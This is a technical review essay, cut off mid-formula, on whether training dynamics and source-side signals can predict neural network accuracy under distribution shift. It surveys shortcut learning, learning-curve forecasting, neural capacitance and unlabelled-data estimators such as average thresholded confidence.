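# Can training dynamics show which neural networks will fail under distribution shift?

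## Distribution shift, training records and what can be predicted

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training on examples. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label such as "cow". The training procedure takes a small batch of pictures, computes a loss (a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels), and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Each change is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Developers then test the network on pictures they held back from training. Those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a good score is evidence of good accuracy only on other pictures from that source.

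Neural networks are often used on data that differ from their training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write P_tr(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and P_te(X, Y) for the joint distribution at test time. A distribution shift occurs whenever the two differ. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The training distribution is also called the source, and the shifted distribution of interest is called the target.

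This definition is so broad that it covers almost anything. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a model can hardly handle even all reasonable shifts at once. It therefore means little to say that a network is robust, or that a signal predicts robustness, without specifying the shift.

### Kinds of shift

The simplest way to produce a distribution shift is to corrupt the inputs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied each by algorithm at five severities and left the labels unchanged. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 distinct corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural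 Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), by the same researchers, describes them as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", so accuracy on corrupted images depends heavily on which severities are averaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones, which matters here because much of the research on training signals uses images of about that size.

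New sites and data sources produce distribution shifts that nobody designed. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it there and at nine new locations in the same region. Its error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new locations was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar at the old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the higher error.

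In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with natural distribution shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, the network classifies whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not included in training.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops, and they report other real shifts, such as between product categories in online reviews, where the drop was modest. A gap can also overstate the harm the shift does, because the target data may simply be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for example, and densely packed heads are hard for any network to detect, wherever its training images came from. Where they could, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by also training on a mixture of source and target data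 and testing on the target, but the two Camelyon17 figures lack that control.

A third kind of shift removes a feature that the network may have relied on. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, built a small artificial case from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and every training image has a coloured pixel in its upper-left corner that matches the label perfectly. The OOD images show the same kind of digits without the pixel. A network that uses only the pixel classifies every source image correctly but has no information for classifying the OOD images.

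Accuracy means something different when the test classes are new. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on one set of classes, such as the ten in the image collection CIFAR-10, and tests them on classes that do not overlap with it, such as those of CIFAR-100. A network has no output for a class it was not trained on, so experimenters usually use a linear probe. They freeze the network, take the feature vectors from its second-to-last layer, fit a simple linear classifier to them for the new classes, and report that classifier's accuracy. "OOD accuracy" in this setting measures how useful the network's features are for a new task, rather than how often a deployed network makes errors on its original one.

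Much of the literature groups shifts into two broader categories, *covariate shift* and *semantic shift*. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not (*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Semantic shift usually means that new classes appear, as in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), though some authors use the term for any change in the labels. The plainer descriptions (corruption, new site, removed feature, new classes) are harder to misread.

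### Grass instead of cows

If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can label the pictures correctly in at least two ways, by the look of the animal or by the green background. Both rules work on the training pictures and on the held-out pictures, because those also show cows on grass. Only the first rule still works on a picture of a cow on a beach.

Beery and colleagues saw something close to this when they ran photographs through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a *shortcut* if it does well on ID tests and fails on OOD tests. The feature behind such a rule, here grass, is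 also called a shortcut, or a spurious feature.

Shortcuts can also make a model fail at a new site. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help predict the disease.

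In the cow example, both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on details that nobody meant to matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many networks with equally strong held-out performance on the training distribution. Those networks may behave very differently on other distributions, for example if one run learned to recognize the animal and another the grass.

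D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, where the shortcut carries information that the intended features lack. If many of the training photographs were so dark that the animal hardly showed, grass would help even an ideal classifier, and every accurate network would rely on it. Repeated runs would then tend to fail in the same way. A signal that ranks runs of the same pipeline is of little use unless the runs differ under the shift.

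Networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary test images often differ more under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices in training such as the initial weights. On ordinary ImageNet images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points under a strong change of brightness, so how much the copies differ depends on the corruption. Accuracy on the ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted ones.

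Koh and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated runs varied only slightly more on OOD data than on ID data. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% on OOD data and 2.0% on ID data, excluding two datasets that score performance on small subgroups. They suggest this may be because their training sets span several sites and because they chose settings using a separate OOD validation set. Underspecification is common, but its size has to be measured for each dataset and shift.

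### What a training run leaves behind

A *training trajectory* is the record of one run over time, and researchers choose what to include in it. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) log four quantities at the end of every epoch: training loss, training accuracy, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio and weight-norm growth. The gradient is the list of numbers that the training procedure uses to set which way each weight moves. Its signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistently it points the same way from batch to batch within an epoch, for a fixed random sample of weights. Weight-norm growth is the relative change in the overall size of the weights since the start of training. They also record once, by default at the second epoch, the share of units in the second-to-last layer whose output is at or below zero.

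Monin logs more, and far more often. Write θ_t for the vector of all weights after step t. At every step the record holds nine quantities:

- the loss and the accuracy on the current batch;
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights, ‖θ_t‖;
- the distance the weights moved in the last step, ‖θ_t − θ_{t−1}‖, and since the start, ‖θ_t − θ_0‖;
- the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top class, averaged over all predictions and again over the correct ones only;
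- the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the network spreads probability evenly over the classes.

The difference in pace is large. Runs in the study by Naik and colleagues last at most 15 epochs, so each gives at most 15 readings of each quantity, while Monin's runs can last 12,000 steps, or ten epochs.

A *checkpoint* is the saved weights of the network at one moment. Anyone who has it can reload the network and compute quantities that nobody thought of during training, on any data, but only for that moment. A trajectory covers the whole run but contains only what somebody chose to log. It shows whether the loss was falling quickly or had been flat for an hour, which a single checkpoint can't show.

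Chou and colleagues define a marker as a function that takes a trained network and an ID dataset and returns one number, so their markers are computed from a checkpoint. These markers and the logged quantities above are all *source-side signals*, which require the network and source data but no target data.

### What to predict, and from what

Three prediction targets are easy to confuse. The first is final ID accuracy, the network's accuracy on familiar data at the end of training. The second is current OOD accuracy, the accuracy the present checkpoint would get if tested on the shifted data. The third is a future fall in OOD accuracy, in which a network that handles the shift at this step stops handling it later in the run.

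Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A forecast of final ID accuracy cannot by itself separate a network that learned to recognize cows from one that learned to recognize grass, although *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found that ID and OOD accuracy often rise together across models. A network can also have good OOD accuracy now and lose it within a few hundred steps, while another can have poor OOD accuracy from the start, so that there is no later drop to predict.

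A future fall also needs a rule for when it has happened. Monin tracks the gap between source accuracy and accuracy on the clean images,

D(t) = |A_source(t) − A_clean(t)|,

and dates the degradation to the first step T_deg at which the gap exceeds 0.05 and goes on exceeding it in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. A warning at step t counts as correct if the degradation follows within 200 steps, that is, if 0 < T_deg − t ≤ 200. Strictly, the rule detects a lasting gap and not a fall. It also fires when source accuracy climbs and clean accuracy stays where it was, and in one of the two kinds of network that Monin trained, this separation was the usual pattern.

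How hard each target is to predict depends on what data is available, and Yu and colleagues classify methods of OOD evaluation on this basis. If labelled target data is available, one can test the network directly. If the target data is unlabelled, such as scans from the new hospital that no doctor has read yet, one can estimate the network's accuracy from its behaviour on that data. If only source data is available, one has to look for properties of the network or its training that correlate with robustness.

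| What to predict | Source data only | Also unlabelled target data | Also labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ID accuracy | Forecast from early training | Not needed | Not needed |
| OOD accuracy now | Indirect signs in the trajectory or checkpoint | Estimate from the network's outputs on the target | Direct test |
| Future fall in OOD accuracy | Early warning from the trajectory | Repeated estimates during the run | Repeated tests during the run |

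The columns describe what a predictor receives when somebody uses it, but building one usually takes more information. Monin's predictor uses only source-side signals, but Monin needed labelled clean images to find out when each past run had degraded and to select the runs for fitting. Source data alone cannot determine target accuracy, so a source-only warning has to rely on earlier runs in which somebody did check it.

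### Scores

Studies of these predictors report their success in a few standard scores. For numerical predictions, such as accuracy, *R squared* gives the share of the variation between runs that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. *Spearman rank correlation* compares only the order of the predicted and actual values and runs from −1 to 1, so a predictor that overestimates every run by ten points can still score 1.

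When the prediction is a yes or no, such as "this run will fail", *ROC-AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one, with 0.5 for chance. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failing runs that the signal flags and the share of sound runs that it doesn't flag. It is useful when failures are rare, because plain accuracy can then be misleading. If 5 runs in 100 fail, a signal that never flags a run has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

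The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that the signal flags. Monin instead calculates the fraction of time windows with a warning in each run without degradation, then averages over runs. The two rates can differ greatly, because a long run has many windows and a warning in any one of them is enough to flag the run.

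## Predicting final accuracy from early training

Developers first forecast final accuracy to save computing time. A developer may train hundreds of candidate networks that differ in architecture or in *hyperparameters* (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which scales every change to the weights). Many candidates turn out badly, and experienced people can often see this from the first few epochs and stop the run. The methods below automate that judgement. They all forecast ID accuracy, and it is an open question whether any part of them also works for accuracy on shifted data.

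### Extrapolating the learning curve

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy against training time. Forecasters usually use validation accuracy, which is accuracy on ID examples held out from training.

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, collected eleven families of formulas whose curves typically rise and then level off. One of them is the power law c − a·t^(−α), where t is training time, c is the level that the curve approaches, and a and α set how far below it the curve starts and how fast it climbs. No single family suits every network, so they model the accuracy at time t as a weighted sum of all eleven:

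y_t = Σ_k w_k f_k(t) + noise, with every w_k positive.

Many settings of this formula fit the first part of a curve about equally well. Domhan and colleagues therefore draw a large sample of plausible settings, extend each one to the end of training, and calculate the probability that the finished network will beat the best one so far. If the probability is below 5%, they stop the run. This roughly halved the time hyperparameter searches took.

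Their model also gives zero probability to any curve that ends lower than it began. This assumption is sensible for accuracy on data from the training distribution, which seldom collapses in a healthy run, but it would be a bad one for OOD accuracy, which can fall while the network keeps improving on that data.

The method also has trouble with short curves. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) reports that the method underestimated networks' final performance when it predicted from only a few epochs, and so stopped every run too early.

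Other researchers used curves from past runs rather than fixed formulas alone. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains that Chandrashekaran and Lane stretched and shifted the curves of completed runs until they matched the new partial curve, then averaged the best matches. Klein and colleagues trained a neural network on past curves to predict the rest of a new one, but kept the formulas of Domhan and colleagues inside the network.

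Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction*, did better than these elaborate approaches by treating the forecast as an ordinary regression problem. They predict final validation performance from the validation accuracies so far, the first and second differences of those accuracies, the number of layers and weights, and the hyperparameters. They fit the regression on 100 completed runs and then apply it to new runs after a quarter of the training.

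The forecasts had an R squared of 0.94 on a varied collection of small image networks and 0.92 on residual networks, a common type of deep image network, with 14 to 110 layers. The partial curve alone gave 0.94 and 0.87. The number of layers and weights gave only 0.27 on the small networks but 0.84 on the residual ones. One could therefore forecast the residual networks' final accuracy quite well before training started, so a signal from training has to be compared with such forecasts to show whether it adds anything.

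Baker and colleagues also compared the methods on networks trained with a smoothly declining learning rate. This should have suited Domhan's formulas, because it caused no sudden jumps in the learning curves. Baker's regression reached an R squared of 0.95. Domhan's method reached 0.48, and only after they removed some extreme errors, while Klein's reached 0.31. The comparison is a little unfair to Domhan's method, which uses no completed runs of other networks. Still, the result suggests that data from a hundred past runs helps prediction more than a good theory of what learning curves look like.

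### Training speed

Another group of predictors uses the training loss and needs no validation data at all. The theoretical motivation comes from Bayesian statistics, where one way to choose between models is by *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model assigned to the training data before it had learned from any of them. By the rules of probability, this splits into one term per example:

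log P(d_1, …, d_n) = Σ_i log P(d_i | d_1, …, d_{i−1}).

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of terms, each measuring how well the model predicts the next example after learning from the earlier ones. A model that learns quickly, needing only a few examples to predict the rest well, therefore gets a high total. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) uses this connection to estimate marginal likelihood from losses sampled along a training run, and derives similar performance estimators for neural networks.

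The simplest score of this kind is the sum of the training losses so far (SoTL). A lower sum predicts a better network. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SoTL works better than extrapolating validation accuracy and needs no tuning for each curve.

The training loss measures how quickly a network fits the labels, regardless of which feature it uses. This limits scores that need only the training loss, though they are otherwise attractive for warning of failure using only source data. For example, a network that used only the coloured pixel in Monin's digit images could fit the training set very quickly and get an excellent score, but it would fail without the pixel.

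### Neural capacitance

*Network properties determine neural network performance* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor to help developers choose which network to *fine-tune*, or train further on a new dataset, from a set already trained on ImageNet. The predictor is meant to identify, early in fine-tuning, which network will end up most accurate.

The idea comes from research on large systems of interacting parts, such as plants and their pollinators. If x_i is the state of part i, for example the abundance of one plant, a general equation for its change over time is

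dx_i/dt = f(x_i) + Σ_j P_ij g(x_i, x_j).

Here f describes how a part changes by itself, g describes how one part affects another, and P_ij is how strongly part j affects part i. Network scientists had found a way to compress the table P into one number that measures the system's resilience. Jiang and colleagues treat a neural network in training as such a system, with its weights as the parts.

A graph represents the network, with one node for each weight. Two nodes are linked if one weight leads into a neuron and the other leads out of it. The links run from later layers to earlier ones because training passes error signals in that direction.

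**Link strengths.** The strength of a link comes from gradient descent, the procedure that changes the weights. If C is the loss, then for weights in neighbouring layers

P_ij = ∂²C / ∂w_i ∂w_j,

and P_ij is zero for all other pairs. This second derivative measures how much a small change in weight j alters the gradient for weight i, and therefore how training will change weight i next. It depends on the current weights and on the training labels, so the strengths change from epoch to epoch although the layout of the graph stays the same.

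**One number.** Let **1** be a column of ones and let δ_in = P**1**, which lists the total strength of the links into each node. The summary, which Jiang and colleagues call *neural capacitance*, is

β_eff = (**1**ᵀ P δ_in) / (**1**ᵀ δ_in).

β_eff is calculated by multiplying each node's total incoming strength by its total outgoing strength, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of all link strengths. For example, if the nodes are three weights in successive layers, with link strengths P_12 = 2 and P_23 = 3, only the middle weight has both incoming and outgoing links. The sum of products is therefore 3 × 2 = 6, the sum of strengths is 5, and β_eff is 1.2. If both strengths halve, β_eff halves to 0.6.

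Jiang and colleagues prove that β_eff is zero once a network has converged, meaning that its gradient is zero, provided its neurons use ReLU, a common activation function. An earlier version of the work, *Neural Capacitance* (Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues, 2022), gives an explicit formula for β_eff in a simple layered network. The numerator contains products of two error signals and the denominator only single ones, so β_eff shrinks as the errors do. One of the journal's reviewers objected that in practice the gradient never reaches zero, because each batch of examples pulls the weights in a slightly different direction. In the published *Peer Review File*, Jiang and colleagues concede that the condition may never hold exactly but defend it as a useful simplification.

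Every network that converges ends near β_eff = 0, so the final value of β_eff can't distinguish an accurate network from an inaccurate one. The information about accuracy comes instead from validation data in the last step.

Calculating β_eff for a whole network with millions of weights takes too much computation. Jiang and colleagues instead replace the network's output layer with a small stack of new layers, the *probe*, built around fully connected layers of 256 and 128 units. They give the probe random weights and freeze them, so that fine-tuning changes only the layers underneath. They then calculate β_eff for the probe alone. This value still changes during training because the signals from the layers below and the errors at the output both change.

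**The fitted line.** After each early epoch, Jiang and colleagues record β_eff on the training set and accuracy on the validation set. They fit a straight line to these pairs,

accuracy ≈ a + b·β_eff,

using a form of linear regression that discourages extreme values of a and b. Since β_eff should be zero at the end of training, the forecast of final accuracy is the height of the line at zero, which is just a. If β_eff falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, for example, a line through the two points gives a forecast of 80%. A statistical criterion decides how many of the noisy first epochs to leave out. Unlike Baker's regression, the method needs no completed runs of other networks.

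### The test on 17 networks

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned 17 ImageNet networks on each of five image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and birds. Each run lasted 50 epochs, and they averaged results over 20 repeats. They used Spearman rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the 17 networks with their order by test accuracy at epoch 50.

The table gives the correlation after five and then ten epochs of observation. "Best so far" predicts that a network's final accuracy will equal its highest validation accuracy so far. NCE is a score that needs no fine-tuning. It measures how well the ImageNet class a network assigns to a picture predicts the picture's label in the new dataset.

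| Dataset | Neural capacitance | Best so far | Baker and colleagues | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.82 |
| SVHN | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.59 | −0.03 |
| Birds | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.05 |

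Neural capacitance was the only method that did well on all five datasets. It beat "best so far" by 0.07 to 0.42, except on CIFAR-100 after ten epochs, where the two tied.

On CIFAR-100 the simpler NCE score did slightly better. The 2022 version, which left NCE out of its comparison, reported a 38.3% improvement over the best alternative on that dataset after five epochs. The 2024 version includes NCE and reports a result 5.7% worse than the best alternative. I would not read much into the gap between 0.77 and 0.82, since 17 networks are too few to separate correlations that close.

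The small sample was also one of the reviewers' main complaints. In response, the researchers tried the method on NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of small image architectures. According to the *Peer Review File*, the correlation was 0.76 on 108 randomly chosen architectures, against 0.68 for "best so far" and 0.52 for counting the weights. After a reviewer worried that this subset might have been picked because it was favourable, the researchers extended the test to 2,160 architectures, and the correlation rose to 0.85. They gave no figures for the simpler rules on the larger sample, so it is unclear how much of the method's advantage remained.

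Another test, on networks that overfit, used only about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The networks averaged 80% training accuracy and 62% test accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual test accuracy was 0.63, but the test included only nine networks.

Jiang and colleagues estimate that a forecast from 10 epochs takes 13% as long as a full 100-epoch run, because calculating β_eff takes about 1.3 times as long as an epoch of training. Their estimate leaves out the 10 epochs of training themselves. Including them brings the total to about 23%, which still saves most of the time needed for a full run.

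### Later work

No independent replication of neural capacitance appears to have been published as of October 2026. The researchers who proposed it ran all the additional tests.

Other work on forecasting ID accuracy includes the telemetry study of 23,788 runs by Naik and colleagues. Yang and colleagues combine early learning curves with scores that need no training. They first rank every architecture in a collection by five such scores, including the number of weights. Then they train about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs, extrapolate the learning curves, and note where the extrapolations disagree with the ranking. They train a model on these disagreements and use it to correct the ranking of the remaining architectures.

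The resulting Spearman correlation was 0.946 on NAS-Bench-201 and between 0.715 and 0.894 on three other collections of image architectures. Neural capacitance reached 0.85 on NAS-Bench-201, but the two studies used different samples of architectures and different training procedures, so the figures can't be used to tell which method is better. Yang and colleagues also report that their method did poorly on a collection of recurrent language networks. So even for ID accuracy, a forecasting method that works on one family of networks may not work on another.

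### A forecast for one distribution

Jiang and colleagues use neural capacitance to forecast ID accuracy. They fine-tune each network on labelled examples from a new dataset, then forecast its accuracy on more examples from that same dataset, so the new dataset is the training distribution in the sense used here. Their terms can make this look like a method for distribution shift, because they call ImageNet the source and the new dataset the target.

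A reviewer argued that if β_eff contains only information about training, there is always some validation set for which the prediction fails, so the method's accuracy must depend on how much the training and validation distributions differ. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers agree and reply that their method assumes both sets come from the same distribution, as supervised learning generally does. They add that predicting validation accuracy from the training set "essentially bridges the distribution shift", but they don't support this with any experiment on shifted data.

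The Camelyon17 tumour classifier, which did much worse at a new hospital, is an example of this limitation. Fitting the line to validation patches from the training hospitals might give a correct forecast of accuracy at those hospitals. But the calculation uses no data from the new hospital, so the forecast would be the same whether accuracy there was 90% or 50%.

Domhan's curves and Baker's regression also forecast only the kind of accuracy they were fitted to, which in these studies was accuracy on the training distribution.

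### Refitting the predictors to an OOD target

The arithmetic of neural capacitance does not require the fitted accuracies to be ID accuracies. A developer could leave β_eff as it is and replace the validation accuracies with accuracies on a labelled sample from the target distribution. The height of the fitted line at β_eff = 0 would then be a forecast of final OOD accuracy. The developer would need only one labelled sample, because the network can be tested on the same sample after each early epoch.

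The sample has to be reasonably large. If true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 images and about 1.4 with 1,000. Extending a line beyond the observed points can magnify these errors.

Anyone who has a labelled target sample can finish training and test the network on it directly, so the refitted forecast would not reduce the number of labels needed. It would save computing time when there are many candidate networks. *Neural Coherence* (2025) addresses a related problem, selecting checkpoints for an OOD task from only a few samples.

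The relationship between β_eff and OOD accuracy may also not be a straight line. As a network fits its training data, β_eff moves towards zero, but OOD accuracy could rise and then fall. A line fitted during the rise would predict a further rise. Neural capacitance is therefore a poor candidate for predicting a future fall in OOD accuracy, even with target labels, unless the fall begins early enough to affect the fit.

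Baker's regression looks easier to adapt because it assumes no particular shape for the curve. One could keep its inputs, which all come from the source side, and fit it to the final OOD accuracy of past runs. In the original study, this would have meant testing 100 finished networks, all of which could have used the same labelled target sample. A new run would then need no target labels, as with Monin's predictor.

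Such a regression would work only for shifts like the one in its past runs, and only if the early curves carry some information about OOD accuracy, which they may not. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, even when their accuracy on corrupted images differed. If the copies' learning curves were as similar as their final accuracies on ordinary images, a regression on validation accuracy could barely have distinguished them and would need other inputs from the training record.

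## Specifying the shift, and what unlabelled data from it add

A regression like Baker's could be refitted to OOD accuracy, but no forecast from the training record alone can be right for every shift.

### One run, two targets

Suppose a network trained on Monin's digit images relies entirely on the coloured pixel in the corner. Its accuracy on digits from new writers will be near 99% if every image still has a pixel that matches the label. If the pixel is gone, accuracy will be near 50%, which is chance for two labels.

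A source-only predictor uses only the training trajectory, the final checkpoint and the source data. There was only one training run, so these are the same whether or not the new images have the pixel, and so is the prediction. A prediction of 99% is right if the pixel stays but 49 points too high if it is removed. The best compromise, 74.5%, is wrong by 24.5 points either way. Logging more quantities doesn't help, because they would also be identical in both cases.

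Source-side signals can still be useful. For example, a signal might show that the network relies on the pixel, which would mean that accuracy will collapse if the pixel disappears. But to predict accuracy from this, somebody has to say which shifts they expect.

A flag therefore needs a stated family of shifts, such as "the corner pixel disappears" or "the scans come from hospitals outside the training set". The family also needs rough weights if its members affect networks differently. Suppose a second network ignores the pixel and gets 97% with or without it. If the pixel disappears in 10% of deployments, the pixel-reading network averages about 94% and is the worse choice. If it disappears in only 2%, the pixel-reading network averages 98% and is the better choice for someone who cares only about the average. For a predictor fitted to past runs, the family is the set of shifts those runs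 were tested on, even if nobody wrote it down.

Averages stop being the right measure when an adversary picks the shift. A spammer, for example, can rewrite a message until it gets past the filter. What matters then is the lowest accuracy within the adversary's reach,

A_adv = min A(Q), taken over every distribution Q in the family,

where A(Q) is the network's accuracy on Q. An adversary who controls the corner pixel would do worse than remove it. They would attach the wrong pixel to every digit and push accuracy to nearly zero. With no limits on the family, the minimum is zero for any network that makes a single error, because the adversary can simply repeat the image it gets wrong. So a flag for adversarial settings has to state what the adversary can change. Good results on shifts that arose by accident are weak evidence here, since an adversary who knows about the flag can search for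 shifts that it misses.

### What unlabelled target data can settle

Unlabelled images from the target would distinguish the two cases above, because they would show whether the pixel is there. Several methods estimate a network's accuracy on the target from such images, the trained network, and labelled source data held out from training. Where unlabelled target data is available, a source-only flag has to be judged against these methods.

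Unlabelled target data cannot always determine a classifier's accuracy on the target distribution. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without further assumptions, knowing the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs p_t(x) exactly is enough to determine target accuracy if and only if it leaves just one possibility for p_t(y | x), the relation between input and label in the target.

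An invented hospital example shows how this can fail. Half of the patients at the training hospital are ill. A shadow appears on 90% of the ill patients' scans and on 30% of the healthy patients' scans. A classifier that reports illness whenever there is a shadow is 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 84% of the scans show the shadow, and there are at least two possible reasons:

- More patients are ill (90% of them), and the shadow is as common within each group as before. This is *label shift*, and the classifier's accuracy is 88%.
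- The shadow has become more common for some other reason, but a scan with a shadow is still as likely as before to come from an ill patient. This is covariate shift, and the accuracy is 77%.

The unlabelled scans look the same in both cases, so a method that gives the right answer for one must give the wrong answer for the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift unless it assumes something about the classifier.

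Assumptions make the problem solvable. Under covariate shift, one can estimate target accuracy by weighting each labelled source example by p_t(x)/p_s(x), which is how many times as common its input is in the target as in the source. But this works only if every target input could also have occurred in the source. Monin's digits violate that condition, because the source contains no image without a pixel.

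### Average thresholded confidence

A network's average confidence is the obvious estimate of its accuracy, but it is usually too high on shifted data. If a network is well calibrated on a set of inputs and its average confidence is 0.9, its accuracy should be about 90%. Networks calibrated on source data tend to be too confident on shifted data.

Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort inputs into two groups:

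1. Give every labelled source validation example a score, either the network's confidence in its top class or the negative entropy of its prediction. A high score should mean that the network is probably right.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of validation examples scoring below t equals the network's error rate on them.
3. Score the unlabelled target examples. The share below t is the estimated error rate.

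For example, if a network gets 920 of 1,000 validation images right, the threshold goes just above the 80th-lowest score. If 230 of 1,000 target images score below it, the estimated accuracy is 77%.

The network can be right on some images below the threshold and wrong on some above it. In step 2, these two groups are the same size, so the errors they cause in the estimate cancel. ATC is accurate on the target exactly when the two groups are also the same size there. If a shift produces so many confident errors that wrong answers above the threshold outnumber right answers below it, the estimate is too high.

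Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text shifts, usually after *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to calibrate its confidence better on source data. With negative entropy, the method had a mean absolute error of 0.80 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet, compared with 6.02 for average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 3.87 and 11.91 points.

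The errors were much larger when the target contained new subtypes of the training classes, as when a network trained on some breeds of dog has to recognize others. On the Living-17 dataset, the error was 11.39 points for new subtypes and 4.21 for other shifts of the familiar ones. On Nonliving-26, it was 18.26 points for new subtypes. ATC still beat the other methods there, but an estimate that is typically 18 points off has little practical use.

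ATC can estimate accuracy correctly despite a shortcut in at least one simple case. Garg and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two inputs, a reliable feature and a shortcut that agrees with the label in most but not all source examples. They prove that ATC's estimate is correct however often the shortcut agrees with the label in the target. The classifier is always right and always scores above the threshold when the shortcut agrees. When it disagrees, a fixed share of the answers are wrong and an equal share score below the threshold. Changing how often the shortcut agrees therefore changes the error rate and ATC's estimate of it by the same amount.

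The proof assumes that the source data include examples in which the shortcut is wrong, and Monin's digits include none. A network that uses only the pixel makes almost no source errors, so any threshold below its lowest source score satisfies step 2. The source data can't determine which of these thresholds to use, although the choice could change the target estimate completely. The proof also assumes that the reliable feature has the same distribution within each class in the source and target. If the feature's range shrinks in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

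### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach compares networks with each other. It builds on accuracy on the line, the finding that for many shifts, OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy after rescaling. The line could be used to estimate a network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, but fitting it directly requires target labels.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit the accuracy line without OOD labels. The *agreement* of two networks is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so it can be calculated without labels. They plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of networks. Whenever the accuracies lay close to a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On a dataset of satellite images, for instance, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for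 agreement.

**The simple version.** Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Fit

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b

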